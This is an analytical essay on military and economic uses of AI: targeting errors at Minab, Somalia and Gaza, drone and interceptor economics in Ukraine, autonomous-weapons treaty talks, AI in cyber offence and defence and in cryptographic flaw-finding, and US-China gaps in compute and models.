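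The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that reporting so far does not establish that an AI system independently chose the school. People mislabeled the site and failed to correct the error. American forces have made terrible errors without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. At Minab, AI seems to have shortened the work during which somebody might have looked at a recent photograph, and given staff a reason to think the software had already done the checking.

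The Pentagon's full report on the school strike might change that picture. In October, officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and they had not released it by 26 November. UN investigators have found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They reported that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

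Minab closely fits James Reason's idea of a latent error, a flaw that does no harm until something triggers it. The targeting data was about nine years out of date, according to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, and the trigger was an order for a huge assault at short notice. Both were foreseeable, because databases go out of date and people check less when they are hurried. A warning that the same database contains other outdated entries would therefore deserve serious attention.

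### Evidence from Somalia and Gaza

The case of one school is not enough to tell whether AI makes targeting more dangerous for civilians in general. Airwars examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. It compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

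Most of the extra deaths come from the extra strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes did so in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, so the rise could easily be chance.

At about the same time, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", loosened the rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and let lower-level commanders approve attacks. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without it. The study therefore can't show that using Maven led to more civilian deaths. But it gives some reason to doubt Palantir's statement that Maven's technology is critical to protecting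 civilians, because nothing in the Somali record suggests less harm. That doubt applies mainly to the early software. Manson reports that the first models were right less than 30 percent of the time, and sometimes less than 10 percent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions.

Shabibi also describes a case in which the detection worked but the attack still ended in disaster. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, spotting the vehicle was prediction, but deciding that the people inside were enemies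 took judgment, which the software did not supply.

Israel has used AI to recommend targets for years, most notoriously in Gaza. Its Gospel system suggests buildings and other sites to strike, and its Lavender system flags people as suspected militants. Georgia Tech classes both as decision-support systems because humans make the final decisions. Republic World gives Lavender a false-positive rate of 10 percent but doesn't say what it is a percentage of.

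If one in ten people on the list did not belong there, a list of 1,000 names would contain 100 mistakes. If instead the software wrongly flagged one in ten of the civilians it assessed, the list would be almost useless. In a population of a million with 10,000 militants, it would name 99,000 civilians, about ten for every militant. The first case is more plausible, because no army could work through the second list. But even that error rate is tolerable only if the list is used to choose people to investigate, and someone has to find the 100 mistakes before it is used to choose people to kill.

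### What it means for a human to decide

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a bad recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The CENTCOM staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence seem to have overlooked the school in this way.

Even with the same software and the same rule that a human makes the final decision, the number of errors that get through depends heavily on the reviewers. The true error rate for Iran is unknown, but suppose that 1 percent of 13,000 recommended targets, or 130, are wrong. If reviewers catch four in five of these errors, 26 get through. If they catch only one in five because they are rushed or trust the software, 104 get through.

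Noema reports that the US Air Force ultimately wants AI to help it hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision, too little time for anyone to study a satellite photograph. The pace on the first day in Iran was much slower, at about 40 targets an hour, but Feldstein says the time for reviewing targets was already extremely short, and the RUSI commentary describes human deliberation as compressed "to the vanishing point".

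The shortage of time was partly a choice. Giving each of 340 targets a day half an hour of review would take 170 hours of work, which 22 people working in parallel could do in eight-hour shifts. Before Hegseth's cuts, the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams had many times that number of people. The first day's strikes also did not need to be rushed, because the United States had chosen when to start the war and a building such as the school could not move. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, says in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack.

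Requiring a human to decide therefore achieves little unless the reviewer can consult information from outside the system and has time to reject its recommendations. A useful measure would be how often reviewers reject targets. If they approve thousands in a row, either the software is extremely accurate or they are not really checking.

More AI could be part of the remedy. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. CENTCOM has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software can compare thousands of targets with the newest photographs without tiring, and such a comparison might have saved the school. But staff could come to rely on the new tools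 just as some relied on the old ones. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it.

### The verdict on targeting

AI targeting is not yet a military game changer by the four tests set out earlier, though it comes close on one. It has not visibly changed combat results. The United States was already far stronger than Iran, so striking faster does not show that the country won fights it would otherwise have lost. Conley's faster warnings are the best evidence of a gain in combat, but the evidence would be stronger with figures on how many aircraft they saved.

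So far the technology has mostly helped states that were already strong. Maven is of little use without satellites, drones and missiles, and according to Georgia Tech's account, it took decades of investment and skilled people to build. Some of the benefit is spreading to American partners, but a poor state without such a partner gains much less. The Washington Institute reports that CENTCOM used a Maven-like tool to support Saudi targeting against the Houthis in Yemen and has announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

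The case that AI is changing how armed forces are organised is stronger. More than 20,000 American military personnel were using Maven by mid-2025, according to Republic World, and the Pentagon has since decided to make it a permanent programme. If 20 people really can do the work of 2,000 in wartime, headquarters will have to change a great deal. The ships, aircraft and missiles that carry out the strikes are still largely the same.

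AI targeting falls furthest short in its political results. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, but his son took over and kept fighting. The technology could also have made American leaders more willing to start the war, if they believed that thousands of rapid strikes would bring a quick victory. Feldstein's remark that the outcome surprised them is consistent with this, but no public evidence shows that faith in AI was decisive.

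A war between equals could lead to a different conclusion. In Hughes's salvo equations, the side that fires first has an advantage, so finding the enemy a few minutes sooner might decide the battle. The war between the United States and Iran could not test this because Iran had no comparable fleet or targeting system.

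## Whether AI favours the attacker: drones, autonomous weapons and cyber operations

Most military uses of AI help both attackers and defenders. Sensors that find an enemy ship a few minutes early help whoever wants to sink it, but they also help a defender see an attack coming. Thieves can use a program that finds flaws in software, and so can the company that wrote the software. A camera that steers a drone into a truck can also steer a defender's drone into the attacking one. Whether AI makes attacking easier overall therefore depends on which side gains more for the money it spends.

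*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, by the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann, defines the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If it takes 3 million dollars of tanks and guns to break through 1 million dollars of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage. If a new weapon lets the attacker break through for 500,000 dollars, the ratio falls to 1 to 2. The ratio does not include the benefit of shooting first, which is very important in Hughes's salvo equations.

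Whether a technology favours the attacker depends on what the attacker is trying to do. A weapon that is excellent for wrecking power stations can be nearly useless for occupying a country. High spending on defence doesn't prove that attackers have the upper hand in cyberspace, though some analysts take it as a sign that they do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attacks can be expensive too and that cost estimates vary widely.

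### What happens when both sides spend more

AI makes many military tasks cheaper for everyone, which has much the same effect as giving both sides a bigger budget. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this tends to help attackers at first and defenders later. Their simplest example is software. Suppose a program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D of them, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

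S = A × (N − D) / N

If the program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Equal investment therefore helps the attacker until both sides have found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender.

Similarly, on land, a wall along half a border is close to worthless because the attacker can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

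In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, missile defence lacks this turning point. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half of the interceptors work, 10 missiles produce 5 hits and 1,000 missiles produce 500. To stop hits from rising with the number of missiles, the defender would have to fill the sky so densely with interceptors that nothing could pass, and the interceptors would get in each other's way. Drones might be different because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered it plausible but far from certain that defenders would eventually win a contest between swarms. Armed swarms were speculative when they wrote, but there is now some evidence from Ukraine.

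### Guidance that survives jamming

Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers block the radio signal, and even without jamming it often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or hills. With onboard guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software follows it in the camera image and steers the drone until it hits. Once the drone has stopped using the radio link, jamming that link has no effect. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares the camera's pictures with stored examples to adjust the motors or control surfaces.

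Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and found that onboard guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). One or two drones can then do a job that used to take eight or nine. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for 50 to 100 dollars.

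If a drone costs 500 dollars without the module and has a hit rate of 15 percent, each hit costs about 3,300 dollars. With a 75-dollar module and a hit rate of 75 percent, each hit costs about 770 dollars. Interviews are weaker evidence than trials, and manufacturers have a reason to overstate how well their products work. But even if guidance raised the hit rate only to 40 percent, each hit would cost less than half as much as without the module.

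People disagree about whether such drones are autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The researchers found no system in Ukraine that located, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine.

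Part of the disagreement is over what counts as autonomous. A drone that follows a truck does not count if its pilot chose the truck. UNN describes a harder case, in which an operator guides a drone to an area and loses contact, and the drone then searches for and identifies a target alone. The drone does select its target in the last part of that flight, although a person chose the area and the kind of target. Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to extend the part of the flight that drones complete without an operator.

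### What it costs to stop a drone

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that costs as little as 35,000 dollars to build. A Patriot missile costs more than 3 million dollars, so shooting down a Shahed with one costs the defender about 85 times what the attacker spent. In 2025 Ukraine began to mass-produce interceptor drones that destroy other drones and cost 3,000 to 5,000 dollars each. President Volodymyr Zelensky put their success rate at more than 60 percent. Yet Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) also reports that in February 2026 they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed a little over 1,500 Russian drones, a success rate of roughly 24 percent. The two rates may measure different things, since some interceptors probably never reached a target.

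At the lower rate and the higher price, and assuming that every sortie uses up an interceptor, Ukraine spends about 21,000 dollars for each Russian drone it brings down, which is still less than the price of a Shahed. But the attacker also gains from the drones that get through. Suppose Russia launches 100 Shaheds for 3.5 million dollars and Ukraine stops 95 of them for about 2 million. Ukraine loses more money than Russia if the other five each do more than about 300,000 dollars of damage, and a large transformer at a power station costs far more than that.

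Interceptors also need costly supporting systems. Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026) includes radars, communications, training and round-the-clock crews in the full cost of an interception. Federico Borsari, a defence analyst, warned in The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful – and cheap – new drone killers* against treating the interceptors as a "silver bullet", since they depend on sensors, fast command and skilled operators. AI also makes some of this support cheaper. Ukraine's Zvook system recognises drones by sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away, and each listening station costs about 500 dollars.

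Russia responded with faster drones. Since late summer it has launched thousands of jet-powered Shaheds, which leave defenders less time to react. Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of them in September and at least 80 percent by early December, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Kyiv Independent, 2026). The Ukrainian General Staff put the rate at 66 percent for October (UA.News, *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026*, 2026) and 77 percent for the week of 22 to 28 November (UA.News, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*).

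Those percentages don't show how much the number of launches grew. Russia launched about 2,730 jet drones in September, and roughly 300 a week got through. In the November week it launched 1,126, and 255 got through. Ukraine's defences had become much better, but nearly as many drones were getting past them, which matches the pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model. Ukraine's F-16 fighters account for 40 percent of the jet drones it shoots down, and they are short of missiles. Cheaper weapons are on the way, including a jet interceptor at under 10,000 dollars. Russia plans to spend 12 billion dollars on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to internal documents cited by Zelensky (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

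Near the front line, Ukraine reported stopping 91 percent of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones that Russia launched in one week, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). About 100 a day still got through. A basic Molniya costs around 1,500 dollars, so an interceptor can easily cost more than its target, and the defender also needs guns, nets or jammers. All these interception rates come from Ukraine, which has an interest in reporting high numbers, and none measures the damage.

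Cheap drones have helped attackers damage cities, and better interceptors have so far limited the harm without reversing that advantage. The United Nations counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in Ukraine in October 2026 than a year earlier, though ballistic missiles contributed. When an army tries to take land, drones seem to help the defender, because troops who gather for an assault are easy to spot and hit. *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (Hammes, 2021) takes this view. But in 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with drones and ground robots and no infantry. This was only one position, but robots that can take ground without the loss of soldiers would remove much of the attacker's disadvantage.

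### Do drones help the weak?

Ukraine is still fighting in the fifth year of the full-scale war, although Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's. One reason is that cheap drones gave Ukraine a substitute for artillery shells and missiles that it could not make or buy in sufficient numbers. This is some evidence that AI and drones together change which states can afford to defend themselves.

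The lesson doesn't apply to every weak state. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024 and 100,000 interceptors in 2025. It has engineers, factories, Western money and allied intelligence, and few poor countries have all of these. Russia uses the same technology and has a larger budget. Where both sides can copy each other within weeks, as in Ukraine, cheap weapons narrow the gap between rich and poor armies but don't close it.

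Armed groups, by contrast, can get the technology for attack without the technology for defence. A guidance module costs less than a mobile phone, and developers trained one Ukrainian target-recognition program on publicly available data. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Such drones give armed groups more power to disrupt a state than to replace one. A group with a few hundred of them could assassinate officials, close an airport or make a road impassable, but it could not protect its own bases from an air force, because that requires radars, trained crews and a steady supply of interceptors.

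### Could autonomous weapons kill millions?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that autonomous weapons are potential weapons of mass destruction. He reasons that killing a million people with rifles or piloted drones takes a very large number of willing participants, because each weapon needs someone to operate it. Autonomous weapons find their own victims, so the number of people a small group can kill depends only on how many weapons it can buy, and small drones are cheap. Such weapons could also pick out victims by age, sex or uniform, and unlike nuclear weapons they would leave the victims' property intact for the killers to take.

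The argument is right about labour but less convincing about supply. The lowest commonly used threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths. If half of all drones killed one person each, the attacker would need 20 million drones, ten times what Ukraine built in 2024. At 1,000 dollars each, they would cost 20 billion dollars. No terrorist group has that much money or could hide the factories, but a great power could pay for the drones over a few years. Russia's plan for 2027 alone comes to more than half that sum.

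Range is a harder limit for a great power. A small battery-powered drone flies for well under an hour, so somebody has to bring it close to its target. Ukraine did this in June 2025, when it hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them near Russian air bases. Other states would have many chances to notice an attempt to do this with millions of drones. Drones with the range of a Shahed would not need to be brought close, but 20 million of them would cost 700 billion dollars. Each Shahed carries a much larger charge and could kill more people, yet Russia has fired tens of thousands at Ukraine without causing deaths near this scale. The comparison is imperfect because Russia aims many of them at power stations rather than crowds.

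Victims would also react. Most people would be indoors after the first hours, and a small explosive charge does little to someone behind a brick wall. Armies would shoot back. Unlike a pathogen, a drone does not multiply on its own. A state able to mount an attack of this size against a foreign country would very likely already have nuclear weapons, which would kill people faster.

Most of these limits weaken when a government attacks people it already controls. It can put the drones wherever it likes, ban the means of defence and repeat the attack for months. Past mass murders needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, police and neighbours, and rulers have sometimes fallen because troops refused to fire. Autonomous weapons would remove that check. That could help make a dictatorship permanent, since the ruler would have less to fear from mutiny. Autonomous weapons alone could in principle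 kill many millions of people, but the plausible attacker is a powerful state targeting a trapped population rather than a terrorist.

### The treaty talks in late 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules by the end of 2026, but a conference of the treaty's parties ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing on any. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

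The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, however many support it. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which has as much reason as any country to want such weapons, supported, or was at least willing to accept, a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

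The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. An autonomous interceptor that attacks only other drones could remain legal under such rules. This distinction makes moral sense and would still allow most air defence. It also fits the analysis above, since the weapons that could commit massacres are the ones that target people.

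Checking compliance would be difficult. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from the outside, but only one was illegal, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test exists for AI, because a drone that needs human permission to fire and one that does not may differ only in a few lines of code, which an army could change overnight.

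States that want a ban could negotiate elsewhere. In October 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for talks on a binding instrument. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, notes that the General Assembly needs only a two-thirds majority, but the major military powers may then stay out. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines took a similar path without the United States, Russia or China, yet it made the weapon disreputable and reduced its use for many years. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do the same for drones that hunt people. It would do less to restrain a great power in a long war, when the pressure to remove the human operator is strongest.

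### Finding flaws and fixing them

In cyber operations, the attacker and the defender often both look for flaws in software, one to exploit them and the other to repair them. Several AI models entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026, which showed that they can carry out real attacks. A company can use the same skill to search its own code for flaws before releasing it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows how much depends on the speed of repair. Suppose a widely used program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have AI that finds 80 of them. If they find flaws independently and the defender repairs its 80, the attacker is left with 16 on average. If they use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving the attacker with even fewer. But the repairs protect only customers who install them, so a hospital that has not installed the update is exposed to all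 80 flaws the attacker found.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) mainly argues that leading technology companies will probably invest in AI for defence but many other organisations may not, and that attackers who do invest will then gain an advantage over them. AI could thus make the best-defended networks safer while making the worst-defended ones easier to break into. Power companies, water utilities and local governments often run old equipment that they cannot update quickly, so the average security of all software would be a poor guide to national security.

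*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which some of the attacker's AI works by weakening the defender's AI. The more a defender relies on AI, the more an attacker gains by interfering with it, and an early defensive advantage can shrink as the defender invests more. Spending more may therefore not be enough to keep defenders safe. We don't know how strong this effect is in practice, but it is a good reason to keep some defences that don't depend on a model's judgment.

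Companies that run closed models can block suspicious users, but the makers of open-weight models cannot. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have about half a year to find and repair flaws before anyone can look for them with an unrestricted model of similar skill. That is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself overnight, but it may be far too short for a pump controller in a water plant. The estimate covers only models on general release, so a government or laboratory with a stronger private model could be ahead of everyone.

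The most promising defensive use of AI may be writing mathematical proofs about software. Testing shows only that a program works on the inputs tried, while a machine-checked proof covers every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take too much work for almost all software; the proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found.

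In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof takes the defender straight to the end of the curve for one kind of flaw, because it leaves the attacker none to find. Attackers cannot copy this gain. But each proof covers only certain errors under certain conditions. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it does not rule out memory errors on larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. No proof about software can stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. The 123 libraries are also a tiny share of the code in use, though the cost of adding more should keep falling.

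### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Cryptography is the hardest case for defenders, because a weakness in a widely used scheme affects every product that relies on it, and replacing the scheme takes years. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

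Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and every extra bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 therefore makes the attacker's task about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

The discovery was a success for the public because it came before anyone had deployed HAWK, so the flaw put nobody at risk. It supports the view that AI helps defenders who use it early. But it also shows that AI can, with few resources, find a flaw in a scheme that experts had trusted for years. A similar discovery about a scheme in daily use would be much more dangerous. Attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them later if the encryption fails, and no update can protect messages they have already copied.

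That concern explains a dispute in early December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying and code-making agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

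The NSA protects American communications, so it has a reason to repair weaknesses before rivals find them, but it also reads foreign communications, so it has a reason to keep weaknesses secret. An outsider cannot tell which motive was behind the request. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

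Goldwasser's argument is strong if other laboratories are close behind. If the lag in advanced cryptography is similar to Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills in general, secrecy would give defenders about half a year, while governments and banks usually need many years to replace a cryptographic standard. That delay would help only if they used it to start replacing the weak schemes, and they can't start until somebody tells them which ones are weak.

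## Economic power and who holds the AI

Drones, interceptors and data centres all cost money, so over decades the size of a state's economy limits the forces it can keep. A bigger economy provides more tax revenue, more capacity to borrow in wartime, more factories that can switch to weapons and more engineers to design them. Turning wealth into military power is slow because governments usually spend only a few percent of national income on defence, warships take years to build and crews take years to train. By 1939 the United States had had the world's largest economy for about half a century, yet its army was smaller than Portugal's. The country turned its car plants and steelworks into military dominance only through a world war and several years of mobilisation.

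Suppose two countries start with equal economies and spend the same share of income on their forces. One grows at 3 percent a year, and the other uses AI to grow at 10 percent. After ten years the first economy is 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34 times its original size and the second is 1.10¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 times, so the faster one is about 1.9 times as large. The gap between their arsenals is smaller, because most of the weapons date from earlier years, when the two economies were closer in size, and over the decade the faster country spends only about 1.5 times as much on its forces.

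If the slower country also raises its growth from 3 to 10 percent, but two years after the leader, the gap stops widening at about 14 percent ((1.10/1.03)² ≈ 1.14). A delay of three months would leave a gap of less than 2 percent. AI therefore gives a country a lasting economic lead only if its rivals cannot get the technology or are slow to use it.

### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

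Economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity and the computer. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) lists three characteristics of such technologies: they spread widely, they lead to many related inventions, and they keep improving. According to the paper, AI appears to have all three.

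Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the state that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy gains the most from it, even if another state invented it or dominates the newest industry. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through dozens of American industries. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could install and adapt the machines. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because American firms used computers in more parts of the economy.

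New technologies take time to spread because firms have to change how they work. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but factories at the time had one large central engine that drove all the machines through belts. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) explains that electricity made a different kind of factory possible only where manufacturers were willing to redesign the old one. The large gains came after the First World War.

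Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI may differ from the earlier technologies in two ways. It may spread faster, because a firm can start using a new model the day it comes out, without constructing new buildings. And if AI speeds up AI research enough, a small lead at the frontier could grow before anyone else catches up, which would make invention matter more than Ding expects.

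### How the United States and China compare

The most lopsided figures are for computing power. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the United States about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15 percent, as of May 2025. Newer estimates by Epoch AI use customs records to track where chips go. Of all the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, the United States received 72 percent and China less than 10 percent, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*. The two sets of figures measure different things, so they do not show that China's share has fallen. The newer estimates do show that the American share of new supply has grown. It was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 through 2024, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

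China received 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip was little more than half as powerful as the world average. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips. The true gap is probably somewhat narrower, because Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out of its totals for China.

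Washington loosened its controls in January 2026. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the new rule could let China buy up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power that Chinese factories could produce that year. But in the first half of the year, Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Impacto Castex's *Nvidia cae al 34% del mercado de chips de IA en China*, which cites these figures from the market researcher IDC, notes that Beijing requires permits even for the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. China seems willing to accept less computing power now to build up its own suppliers.

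The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

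Other measures give a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from before this year's Kimi models, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress estimates the overall American lead over China at about six and a half months. The institute calculates that America's advantage in computing power should be worth about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories recover half of that through distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. If that is right, American companies would widen the lead by stopping distillation.

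Most people and organisations cannot run the best open-weight models on their own machines. Kimi K3, an earlier version, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the non-profit Mozilla describes a setup for it with at least 64 AI chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A poor state that wants to run its own copy of a leading model still has to buy or rent expensive hardware.

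China's best claim to an advantage in AI is its researchers. Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race* cites a finding by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the United States leads in every field of AI except human resources. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, but many of them work in America. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. The American lead in talent therefore depends on researchers educated in China, and a hostile immigration policy could damage that lead faster than any Chinese subsidy could.

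People also often count electricity in China's favour, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. American data centres used 224 of the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used worldwide last year, and the International Energy Agency expects them to need up to 430 by 2030, according to Világgazdaság's *Valóban szárnyal az amerikai gazdaság, vagy csak az AI-beruházások hajtják a növekedést?* (2026). That increase would equal the output of about two dozen large nuclear reactors running nonstop. Qian answers that industry takes almost two thirds of China's power and that electricity cannot replace missing chips. That is true for now, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that even in the United States, chip production was limiting the construction of AI computing capacity. If chip supply catches up, China's ability to build power stations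 quickly will matter more.

Chinese models lead on one measure of adoption and American models on another. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send work to hundreds of models, Chinese models recently handled 73 percent of the text and American ones 19 percent. But American models had 81 percent of app downloads in the third quarter, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Developers who use OpenRouter can easily switch to the cheapest model, which favours Chinese models, while the download figures mostly reflect consumers. Ding's theory concerns how deeply ordinary factories, hospitals and ministries use AI, which neither figure measures. Carollo and colleagues found that American adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

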